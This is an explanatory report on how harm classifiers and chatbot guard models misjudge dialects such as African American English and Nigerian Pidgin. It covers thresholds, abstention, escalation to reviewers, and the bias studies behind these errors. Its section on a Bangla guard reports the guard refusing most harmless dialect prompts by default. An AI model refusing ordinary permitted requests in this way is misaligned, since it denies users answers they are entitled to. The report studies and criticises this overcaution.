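# Should harm classifiers abstain or escalate when they meet unfamiliar dialects and idioms?

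## What can a harm classifier do when it is unsure?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, for example because it is hateful, threatening or dangerous. Social media platforms run harm classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Most of these models were trained mostly on standard English. Many people instead write in African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, in Nigerian Pidgin, or in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, or they mix two languages in one message. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of automatic abuse detection, count the wrongful flagging of AAE posts among the harms the technology has already done. An operator who knows that a classifier is weak on such text must choose whether the system acts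 on the score anyway, withholds a verdict, or passes the text to a judge who knows more.

### From a post to a decision

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, give an example in African American English (AAE) that starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The standard English version starts "I am so happy". De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that AAE is a rule-governed variety. One of its rules uses an unchanging "be" for habitual or repeated actions, so the example means that the writer is happy every time they wake up from a bad dream.

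Suppose that someone posts the sentence on a large platform. First a classifier gives it a score. Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that researchers and publishers have used for years, gives a number from 0 to 1. According to *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), the number stands for the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. A score of 0.6 therefore means that roughly six readers in ten would object, and it says nothing about how badly. (Much of the research on dialect errors used this scorer, which will go out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

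A classifier's score has no effect until a rule turns it into an action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The simplest such system has two thresholds, scores at which the action changes. For example, it might allow everything below 0.5, flag everything at 0.9 or above, and send the rest to review. With invented scores of 0.6 for the dream sentence and 0.1 for its standard English version, the first would go to review and the second would appear at once, although both report the same relief.

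### False positives and misses

The system's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. Moving a single threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The table shows this for 1,000 imaginary posts, 900 harmless and 100 harmful.

| Flag at or above | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate | Harmful posts missed | Miss rate |
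|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 5% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1% | 50 | 50% |

Reducing wrongful flags means missing more harmful posts because the scores of harmless and harmful posts overlap. If every harmful post outscored every harmless one, some threshold would separate them without error. Meta describes the same problem, saying that technology that is too aggressive removes millions of innocent posts, while technology that is too lax fails to act on harmful ones. Even a modest false positive rate can produce many wrongful flags when most posts are harmless, which is why half of the 180 posts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 are harmless.

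An operator can calculate both rates separately for a group of writers, because the overall figure may hide a large gap between groups. If 50 of the 900 harmless posts are in AAE and 15 of those score 0.5 or more, the false positive rate is 30 percent for AAE and about 9 percent for the other posts (75 of 850), while the overall rate in the table is still 10 percent.

With the thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 used together, the system allows 820 posts, 10 of them harmful, and flags 59, 9 of them harmless. The remaining 121 posts, 81 harmless and 40 harmful, go to human reviewers, which makes the review rate 12.1 percent. The system decides the other 87.9 percent by itself. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) call this share coverage in *AI, Meet Human*, their survey of decision systems that combine people and machines. Automatic wrongful flags fall from 90 with a single threshold at 0.5 to 9 with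 both, but whether that gain is real depends on what happens to the 121 posts sent for review.

### Unfamiliar text

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular rules. The dream sentence is one example, and "she fun" is another, because AAE lets speakers leave out a form of "to be". A creole is a full language that grew out of contact between other languages. Nigerian Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar, and "I wan chop rice" is correct Pidgin for "I want to eat rice". Code-mixing means using two languages in one message, as in the Hindi and English "Kal meeting hai, don't be late" ("There's a meeting tomorrow, don't be late"). An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. Singaporeans praise a dish as "die die must try", meaning you have to taste it whatever it takes.

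All of these may be out of distribution for a classifier trained on standard English, meaning that they are unlike its training data. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of language-understanding tests converted into AAE, treats standard American English as in-distribution and AAE as out-of-distribution.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, describe two ways a text can differ from the training data, based on a split between features that bear on the label and features that form the background. In a background shift, the style or genre changes but the features that bear on the label do not, as when a model trained on film reviews is given book reviews, where "best" still signals praise. In a semantic shift, the features that bear on the label change, most clearly when a text belongs to a category missing from the training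 data. The dream sentence is close to a pure background shift, because its grammar is new to the classifier but doesn't affect whether the sentence is a threat. "Die die must try" is harder to place, because a classifier is usually right to give weight to the word "die" but should give it none here.

An unfamiliar text does not always get a borderline score. Punzi and colleagues distinguish rejecting novelties, which differ greatly from the training data, from rejecting ambiguities, which lie near the boundary between two verdicts. The review band between 0.5 and 0.9 catches only ambiguous scores. A post in Nigerian Pidgin might resemble nothing in the training data and still score 0.95 or 0.02. The thresholds would then send it straight to flag or allow, and no one would learn that there was a doubt. How often this happens depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence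 matches how often it is right. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that confidence can even run opposite to human disagreement.

### Where the problem appears

On a platform, the classifier judges posts that other people will read, and a mistake can remove an acceptable post or leave an abusive one up. Meta is moving towards having AI systems make most routine enforcement decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems will cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones handled about 80 languages, and promises better handling of regional slang. Its example from early tests is a fake sporting goods shop with a suspicious web address and unusually low prices, which is little evidence of how well the systems handle slang.

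Chatbots can also use harm classifiers, called guard models, to check requests before they reach the chat model or to check the model's answers. If someone types the dream sentence into a chatbot and asks why bad dreams feel so real, a guard model can block the request before the chat model receives it.

The chat model can also refuse a request itself. It may decline outright (a hard refusal), or evade the request or ask for information it already has (a soft refusal). There is usually no separate score or threshold that the operator can adjust, because the tendency to refuse comes from the model's training. A block by the guard and a refusal by the chat model can look the same to the user, but they need different fixes.

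The word "abstain" has two meanings here. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in large language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query. A classifier abstains when it gives no verdict on a text. A guard model may abstain on the dream sentence and let it pass, in which case the user still gets an ordinary answer.

### The possible responses

Faced with a doubtful text, a system can do any of the following.

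- Decide anyway. The system applies its threshold as if there were no doubt. This is fast and cheap, and it leaves the classifier's dialect errors as they are.
- Abstain. The classifier gives no verdict, and some other rule determines what happens to the text.
- Escalate to a person. A reviewer reads the post, ideally one who knows AAE and sees at once what "I be so happy" means.
- Escalate to another model, perhaps a larger one, or one with training on the dialect in question.
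- Ask the user. A chatbot can ask what a phrase means. A platform can ask a writer to reconsider a post before it appears, a measure that Kiritchenko and colleagues discuss under the name of nudging.

Operators can combine these responses. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) have five copies of one language model judge each post, each instructed to stress a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. If the five give similar reasons but fewer than four agree on a verdict, the post becomes a candidate for human review. The best response in a given case depends on how much harm a wrongful flag or a miss would do and what resources a review would take.

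Escalation passes the text to a judge with more knowledge, context or authority, and leaves the verdict open. Referral means reporting the user to a school, the police or another outside body. At Meta, people make both kinds of decision. They rule on appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled, which is escalation, and they inform law enforcement where the law requires it, which is referral. The distinction matters a good deal for dialect. A needless review of the dream sentence takes a reviewer a few seconds, but if the platform needlessly reports to a school that a pupil keeps writing about nightmares, other people act on the report and the platform cannot take it back.

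### Every abstention needs a default action

Without a further judge, abstaining has the same effect as using a single threshold, because the platform must still show the post or hold it, and the chatbot must still answer the request or not. Suppose no reviewer is available for the 121 posts in the review band. If the platform shows them all, it ends up with 9 wrongful flags and 50 misses in total, the same as with a single threshold of 0.9. If it holds them all, it ends up with 90 wrongful flags and 10 misses, the same as with a threshold of 0.5.

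The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that add a third label, "controversial", to the usual "safe" and "unsafe". To find training examples for it, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a looser model and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed, which is much like a band between two thresholds. The system still has to treat a controversial request as one or the other, so it counts it as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Which mode performs better depends on the benchmark. On English prompts from ToxicChat, the largest model's F1 score (out of 100, lowered by both false flags and misses) is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

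A platform can choose a default between showing a post normally and removing it. Bluesky, a social network, attaches labels to posts, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists default actions such as showing a warning or hiding the post. The paper treats labels that arrive within seconds as probably automatic and labels that take hours or days as a sign of human involvement. So even when a person reviews a post, the default may apply for most of the time that people would have been reading it.

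Chatbot users expect a reply in seconds, so the system's default action settles nearly every case in which the classifier is unsure. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for chatbots that serve Bangla speakers, a related case, though the dialects are Bangla rather than English. The guard estimates the probability that each prompt is unsafe, safe, or "safe-sensitive", a label for delicate requests that deserve a careful answer. It refuses when the unsafe probability reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it chooses "review" if no label's probability exceeds 0.55, and allows the prompt if one does. In the experiments, no person reviewed the prompts marked "review". The system skipped the chat model and sent a fixed refusal or request for clarification.

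This rule can withhold an answer even when the guard's probabilities favor giving one. For example, a guard might assign a prompt probabilities of 0.50 for safe, 0.30 for safe-sensitive and 0.20 for unsafe. The first two add up to an 80 percent chance that the prompt should be answered, but the highest single probability is only 0.50, so the prompt goes to "review" and the user gets no answer.

With the guard in place, 60.7 to 73.3 percent of harmless dialect prompts were refused or redirected, depending on the chat model, compared with 33.3 to 40.0 percent for standard Bangla. Claude Opus 4.8 refused none of the harmless dialect prompts without the guard and 73.3 percent with it, so most of the refusals came from the guard. These figures are tentative because the test set held only 28 harmless dialect prompts, which came from a different source than the standard Bangla ones. The scoring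 also looked for refusal phrases in answers that were often cut off at a length limit, so it may have undercounted the chat model's own refusals. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the guard treats dialect as highly uncertain input. If they are right, the guard registered its uncertainty and refused by default.

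## How often do classifiers misjudge text written in dialect?

Studies of English dialects use far larger test sets than the Bangla experiment did, and most concern AAE on Twitter. Even with large test sets, the main difficulty is confirming that the texts are both in the dialect and harmless, which is necessary to calculate a false positive rate for the dialect. In most studies, researchers have had to guess at one or both.

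### Five Twitter datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five public collections of labeled tweets. The collections came from Waseem and Hovy (2016), Waseem (2016), Davidson and others (2017), Golbeck and others (2017), and Founta and others (2018). The classifiers simply counted words and phrases of up to three words and otherwise ignored word order. Davidson and colleagues expected any bias to come from the training data, so they saw little need for more sophisticated models.

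They then ran every classifier on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and on tweets by people who wrote mostly in standard English. The dialect labels came from a 2016 model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, which combined tweet locations with census data to learn which words are typical of which population groups. A writer counted as an AAE user if the model attributed, on average, at least 80 percent of their language to the vocabulary it associated with Black Americans. This gave 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million standard English ones to sample from.

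| Training data | Label | AAE tweets flagged | Standard English tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
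| Founta and others | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The Waseem and Hovy classifier also had a label for racism. It applied this label to AAE tweets about half as often as to the other tweets, but to at most 0.3 percent of either group.

These flag rates are not error rates, because nobody had labeled the test tweets for abuse. A higher rate for AAE could mean more wrongful flags or more tweets that deserved one. To help separate these explanations, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was the spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. Among tweets with that word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson data classified 57.8 percent of the AAE tweets as hate speech, against 64.5 percent of the standard English ones. But among tweets with the word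 "bitch", the Founta classifier classified 7.4 percent of AAE tweets and 2.7 percent of standard English tweets as hateful, a wider ratio than in the main comparison.

The n-word spelling appeared in about 2.25 percent of AAE tweets and 0.15 percent of the others, and the Founta classifier labeled over 90 percent of tweets containing it hateful in both groups. That accounts for roughly 1.9 of the 5 percentage points between the groups' overall rates. Most of those flags are presumably wrong, even though the classifier flags tweets containing the word at almost the same rate in both groups. The other 3 points could come from other keywords, harmless features of AAE, or real differences in what people tweeted.

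The classifiers also identified hate speech poorly, regardless of dialect. On held-out tweets from their own datasets, only about a third of those that the Davidson and Founta classifiers flagged as hateful were labeled hateful.

### The audit of toxic-bert

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) made a similar comparison using toxic-bert, a publicly available toxicity classifier built by further training the language model BERT on labeled comments. Ghimire ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets from the same Blodgett collection. The mean toxicity score was about 1.9 times as high for AAE (0.279) as for standard English (0.148). The relative gap was widest for "identity hate" (0.046 against 0.005) and narrowest for threats (0.0076 against 0.0057). The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the mean.

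Ghimire also plots the false positive rate for each dialect, and the rate is higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes. But the calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so it counts every flag as a false positive. Ghimire acknowledges that some could be toxic.

This assumption can make a small gap look large. Suppose a classifier flags 250 of 1,000 AAE tweets and 130 of 1,000 standard English tweets, and that 200 and 80 of those flagged tweets, respectively, are abusive. If it has caught all the abuse, it has wrongly flagged 50 of 800 harmless AAE tweets (6.3 percent) and 50 of 920 harmless standard English ones (5.4 percent). Ghimire's method would give error rates of 25 percent and 13 percent. The audit doesn't show whether the real tweets divide this way. The AAE tweets did get higher obscenity scores (0.186 against 0.077), which may mean they contained more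 swearing, but those scores come from the model being audited.

The dialect labels are also unreliable. Davidson and colleagues averaged over all of a person's tweets, while Ghimire selected single tweets, which may contain very little evidence of dialect. One tweet in the AAE set is just "Smh" ("shaking my head"), which people of all backgrounds type.

### Error rates against human labels

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used test tweets with human labels, so they could calculate false positive and miss rates directly. They pooled tweets from four of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues had used. A BERT classifier trained on the pool flagged 30.0 percent of harmless AAE tweets and 4.6 percent of harmless standard English tweets. But it missed only 0.8 percent of toxic AAE tweets,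 compared with 15.6 percent of toxic standard English tweets.

If the 30 percent figure is right, reviewing flagged AAE posts would be well worth the effort, because they would include a large share of the harmless ones and the classifier would have missed hardly any abuse. But the figure is based on very few tweets. Annotators had labeled 94 percent of the AAE tweets in the pool as toxic, which left at most a few dozen harmless ones for the test. The test set from one source dataset contained about 13 harmless AAE tweets.

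Some of the labels are also wrong. Annotators marked as toxic a tweet about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day, so flagging it counts as correct and clearing it counts as a miss. Halevy and colleagues examined the 17 AAE tweets that their own system got wrong in one run and attributed 6 of the errors to the labels. Labeling harmless tweets as toxic hides wrongful flags, so the true false positive rate for AAE could be higher than 30 percent. It also makes the 0.8 percent miss rate hard to trust, because some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged were probably harmless.

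The gap almost closes when only hateful tweets count as positive. BERT then wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of AAE tweets and 2.4 percent of standard English ones, and it missed slightly over half of the hateful tweets in both groups. Annotators labeled only 8 percent of AAE tweets as hateful, so many more AAE tweets count as negative in this comparison. The classifier is weak, and the result may not carry over to better ones. Still, it suggests that much of the dialect gap comes from the broad category of offensive language, and that an operator who flags only hate speech may have a smaller problem than one who flags everything rude.

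Classifiers flagged AAE more often in all three studies, but the studies are not fully independent. All three use the Blodgett model to identify AAE, and two take their test tweets from the same collection.

### Fifty rewritten dialects

A researcher can avoid guessing whether a text is harmful or which dialect it is in by rewriting labeled standard English texts in a chosen dialect. If the rewriting preserves the meaning, the label stays correct, and any change in the classifier's output must come from the change in language.

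*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested disinformation detectors on texts rewritten into 50 English dialects, so it does not directly measure errors on hate or threats. A false positive here is an authentic text that the detector labels as fake. The texts came from nine existing collections. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote them, applying whichever of its 189 grammar rules linguists have documented for each dialect. For example, it turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces". After filtering, the dataset contained about 195,000 texts.

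Lucas and colleagues tested 16 detectors. They trained seven BERT-type language models and three older neural networks on the task. The other six were small general-purpose language models, which received only an instruction to answer "real" or "fake". The table gives the false positive rate and then the miss rate, in percent, for four of the trained detectors. All four were trained only on standard English, and humans wrote all the texts.

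| Detector | Standard English | Rural AAE | Nigerian English | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 1.9 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.0 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 1.9 / 4.8 |
| BERT-Large | 2.0 / 1.8 | 3.8 / 5.0 | 3.7 / 4.6 | 3.8 / 5.2 |
| BiGRU | 2.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 19.3 | 2.3 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 7.0 |
| dEFEND | 1.8 / 3.1 | 1.0 / 26.7 | 1.2 / 8.4 | 1.4 / 12.5 |

Misses grew much more than false positives. For mDeBERTa, one of the most robust detectors, the false positive rate barely changed while the miss rate almost tripled. The older networks, BiGRU and dEFEND, did far worse on some dialects, and dEFEND missed more than a quarter of the disinformation in rural AAE. One detector flagged the false claim "Getting a flu shot increases the risk of coronavirus by 36%" in standard English but missed it in Maltese English.

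When the texts also included AI-generated ones, the detector RoBERTa missed 46 to 54 percent of disinformation, depending on the dialect, and another detector, XLM-R, missed 80 to 85 percent. Dialect doesn't explain all of these misses, because RoBERTa already missed 21 percent in standard English and XLM-R 53 percent. Lucas and colleagues estimated these rates from F1 scores and mark them as awaiting recalculation.

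Most of the general-purpose models also did worse on dialect. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score fell from 87.3 in standard English to an average of 67.2 across the dialects, and Mistral-7B's fell from 89.3 to 78.3. Llama-3.2-1B scored close to zero on the dialects because 98 percent of its replies were neither "real" nor "fake", but it could hardly do the task in standard English either, where it scored 2.1.

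The split between false positives and misses is not usable for these models. Lucas and colleagues report that Mistral-7B missed about 99 percent of the disinformation, which is impossible for a detector with an F1 score of 78.3. They also conclude that the general-purpose models over-flag every dialect, but they counted false positives relative to each model's own verdicts on the standard English versions. This sets the starting rate at zero, so the rate can only go up.

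The results for the trained detectors conflict in a similar way. In a separate analysis, Lucas and colleagues counted the errors that appeared only after rewriting and found 27,020 false positives and 4,169 misses, a ratio of 6.5 to 1 in the opposite direction from the table above. An excess of authentic texts in the test data might explain part of this difference, but not all of it. The count includes 6,094 new false positives from dEFEND, or about 122 per dialect. Since no dialect has more than 4,247 texts, dEFEND's average false positive rate would have to be at least 2.9 percent, but the rates that Lucas and colleagues report for it do not exceed 1.9 percent in any dialect.

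*DIA-HARM* is decent evidence that dialect makes detectors less accurate, but poor evidence about whether they wrongly flag harmless posts or miss harmful ones. The difference matters a lot to an operator, because a reviewer who checks flagged posts can correct wrongful flags but will never see the harmful posts the system let through.

Whether a detector more often flags harmless text or misses harmful text may change with its training data. When Lucas and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on dialect texts, it wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of authentic texts in rural AAE and missed 2.2 percent of the disinformation. After they added standard English to the training data, it wrongly flagged 2.2 percent and missed 5.2 percent. An operator who retrains a classifier would therefore need to measure both error rates again.

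The rewriting is the weakest part of the study. "I voted with Trump on trade" became "She voted Trump trade" in the supposed English of the Channel Islands, which changes who voted. A text in "Aboriginal English" refers to restoring "#gunright them to felon them". Lucas and colleagues checked the changes against a linguistic atlas, and in human-written texts an average of only about 20 percent matched a documented feature of the dialect. They argue that their results are a lower bound, since real dialect differs from standard English in vocabulary and usage as well as grammar. That would follow if the rewrites were good dialect, but where they are garbled, a detector may be reacting to nonsense, and the error rates could just as well be too high. Lucas and colleagues know of no dataset of disinformation originally written in these dialects, so nobody can yet check whether the error rates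 are too high or too low.

### Nigerian Pidgin

*DIA-HARM* includes Nigerian English, which is distinct from Nigerian Pidgin. A limited search found no measured false positive rate on Pidgin for any current harm classifier or guard model.

Labeled data would make these misjudgments fairly easy to measure. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of hate speech and abusive language datasets for African languages. An operator could run the classifier on Pidgin posts that competent speakers have labeled harmless and count the flags.

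Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated languages with little training data. They searched only for publications in English, and they think the true share is probably lower.

The closest evidence on a guard model concerns Igbo, another Nigerian language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the guard model ShieldGemma-27B classified 6 percent of misinformation prompts as unsafe in English, 2 percent in Nepali and none in Igbo. This is only weak evidence of more misses outside English, because the guard already missed 94 percent of the English prompts and had little room to do worse. The test could not measure wrongful flags because it contained no harmless prompts.

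Classifier errors on Pidgin could resemble those on either AAE or Igbo. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so a classifier may misread familiar words, such as "chop" (eat) in "I wan chop rice", and wrongly flag harmless posts. But it might also give a low score to a threat written in unfamiliar grammar with a few words it has never seen. Neither error rate has been measured, so an operator with Nigerian users can't tell whether showing doubtful Pidgin posts or holding them would be the safer default.

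### The measurements side by side

Most of the systems in the table are old or small, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. The figures are therefore better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often a large platform's current system makes them.

| Study | Variety | System | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | AAE | Five word-counting classifiers | More flags; share of wrongful flags unknown | 1.4 to 2.7 times the standard English rate for most labels |
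| Ghimire | AAE | Toxic-bert | Higher scores; share of wrongful flags unknown | Mean toxicity 0.279 against 0.148 |
| Halevy and colleagues, toxic label | AAE | BERT | More false positives, fewer misses | False positives 30.0% against 4.6%; misses 0.8% against 15.6% |
| Halevy and colleagues, hate label | AAE | BERT | Slightly more false positives | False positives 3.5% against 2.4%; misses 52.4% against 53.4% |
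| Lucas and colleagues, *DIA-HARM* | 50 rewritten English dialects | Disinformation detectors (related case) | Disputed; reported rates show mainly misses | mDeBERTa on rural AAE: misses 5.0% against 1.7%; false positives 2.6% against 1.9% |
| *To Lie or Not to Lie?* | Igbo (related case) | ShieldGemma-27B | More misses | 100% missed against 94% in English |
| None found | Nigerian Pidgin | Current classifiers and guard models | Unknown | Unknown |

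## Why does harmless dialect or idiom look harmful to a classifier?

Harmless dialect can look harmful to a classifier for two main reasons. The classifier may have seen so little of the dialect that it can't tell what a post means, or it may have seen the dialect mostly in posts that annotators labeled harmful and learned to link the two. Unfamiliarity should leave the classifier unsure, while a learned link should make it confidently wrong. An operator's review band only catches posts with unsure scores, so it would probably miss errors caused by a learned link.

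Suppose a classifier just counts words, and half of its training tweets are toxic, so a text with no evidence either way scores 0.5. A word it has never seen leaves the score at 0.5, at the edge of the review band. But suppose "finna" (AAE for "about to") appeared in 80 toxic training tweets and 20 harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds of toxicity by 4 and raises the score to 0.8. A second word with the same history raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the score to 0.94, and the system flags the post without review. Harmless posts that contain more AAE therefore get higher toxicity scores from this classifier.

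Real classifiers are less tidy. They can give unfamiliar text an extreme score too, so a confident error doesn't prove a learned link.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that a shortage of data can't be the whole problem, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dataset can contain a lot of English and hardly any AAE. Experiments that change one of the two causes and hold the other fixed are more informative.

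### How AAE became linked with harm

Part of the link comes from how researchers collect tweets. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), reports that harmful posts make up at most 3 percent of Twitter. Labeling a random sample would therefore be expensive and turn up few harmful posts, so dataset builders search for words that often occur in abuse. The search for the Davidson dataset started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. A search like this finds AAE writers' tweets that contain a listed word and skips their tweets about dinner or work. That would help explain why annotators had labeled 94 percent of the AAE tweets in Halevy and colleagues' pool as toxic.

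In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used the Blodgett model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be AAE and correlated this with the annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With "hate speech" in the Davidson data it was slightly negative (-0.06), which fits Halevy and colleagues' finding that the dialect gap nearly disappears when only hate speech is counted.

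Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset. The network trained on the Davidson data wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of non-offensive AAE tweets "offensive", compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English (the model's category for words typical of white Americans). With the Founta data, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. The non-offensive tweets in the Davidson data include some that annotators had labeled hate speech, so 46.3 percent is not quite the false positive rate on harmless tweets. The same network still classified 94.3 percent of all AAE tweets correctly, because so few of them were non-offensive.

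They also ran the networks on tweets by 3,184 white and 374 African American people who had stated their race in a survey. The Davidson network was about 1.5 times as likely to label the African American authors' tweets offensive as the white authors' tweets. Nobody had labeled these tweets for toxicity, so the result depends on assuming that both groups are equally rude. But it doesn't depend on the Blodgett model, which nearly all the other evidence on AAE uses.

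A classifier can mislabel harmless dialect with high confidence. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent. In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers don't take the sentence as an insult.

### What the annotators knew and believed

Annotators usually see a tweet with no information about who wrote it. To test whether this affects the labels, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about AAE tweets.

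| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. So annotators label the same words differently depending on what they know, and a classifier trained on labels from uninformed annotators will reproduce their misreadings. The experiment doesn't establish which answers were correct, though. The sample deliberately included tweets with toxic labels, and Sap and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that some workers avoided calling a tweet offensive so as not to seem prejudiced.

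Annotators' beliefs seem to matter less than their knowledge of the dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Their scores had no significant relationship with how offensive they found those posts. Scores were much more strongly related to racism ratings for posts that expressed anti-Black views, which people with higher scores tended to rate as less racist (a correlation of -0.574).

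The effects were somewhat clearer in a second experiment with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts containing the n-word spelling that ends in "-a". Black and white annotators did not differ in their ratings of AAE in either experiment. On this evidence, an operator shouldn't expect to get different labels just by hiring Black annotators.

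The best test of a learned link comes from Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021). In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, they kept the training tweets but changed some of the labels. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite AAE tweets from the Founta data in white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabeled the original tweet as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets.

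A classifier trained on the new labels had a false positive rate of 12.7 percent on AAE, down from 16.8 percent with the old labels. Both classifiers were trained on the same tweets, so greater familiarity with AAE can't explain the improvement. Changing the labels alone removed about a quarter of the wrongful flags. The rest could come from remaining wrong labels, the keyword searches, or unfamiliarity. The relabeling was rough (the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent), and the test labels probably contain the same kinds of mistakes, so the true effect may be larger or smaller.

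### Words or grammar?

A classifier could learn to associate harm with particular words in AAE or with its grammar. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be AAE according to the Blodgett model. They also replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

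| Training data and label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hate speech | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Word choice clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. When Harris and colleagues inspected 50 reworded tweets, only 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. In one case, the rewording turned a tweet into a complaint about "relationship or man problems", and the Davidson classifier changed its label from "offensive" to "hate speech". Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*. They confirmed that removing swear words leads to fewer flags, but found that the results were very sensitive to the choice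 of substitutes.

Harris and colleagues listed AAE grammatical phrases, such as "he be" and "ain't nobody", in four groups. The Davidson classifier labeled between 25 and 29 percent of the tweets in each group offensive, about the same as for the whole collection, so Harris and colleagues conclude that these features have little effect. But every tweet in the comparison was probably AAE, so the result only shows that the classifier labels AAE tweets with these phrases offensive about as often as other AAE tweets. Grammar could still be raising the scores of all of them relative to standard English.

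Training a classifier to rely less on swear words can lower its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier flagged 64.7 percent of harmless tweets containing general swear words (those that don't refer to a social group). A training method that discouraged reliance on such words cut this to 43.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent. Swear words are good predictors of the toxic label in this dataset, so a classifier that ignores them scores lower on a test labeled by the same annotators.

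### The image-filter study

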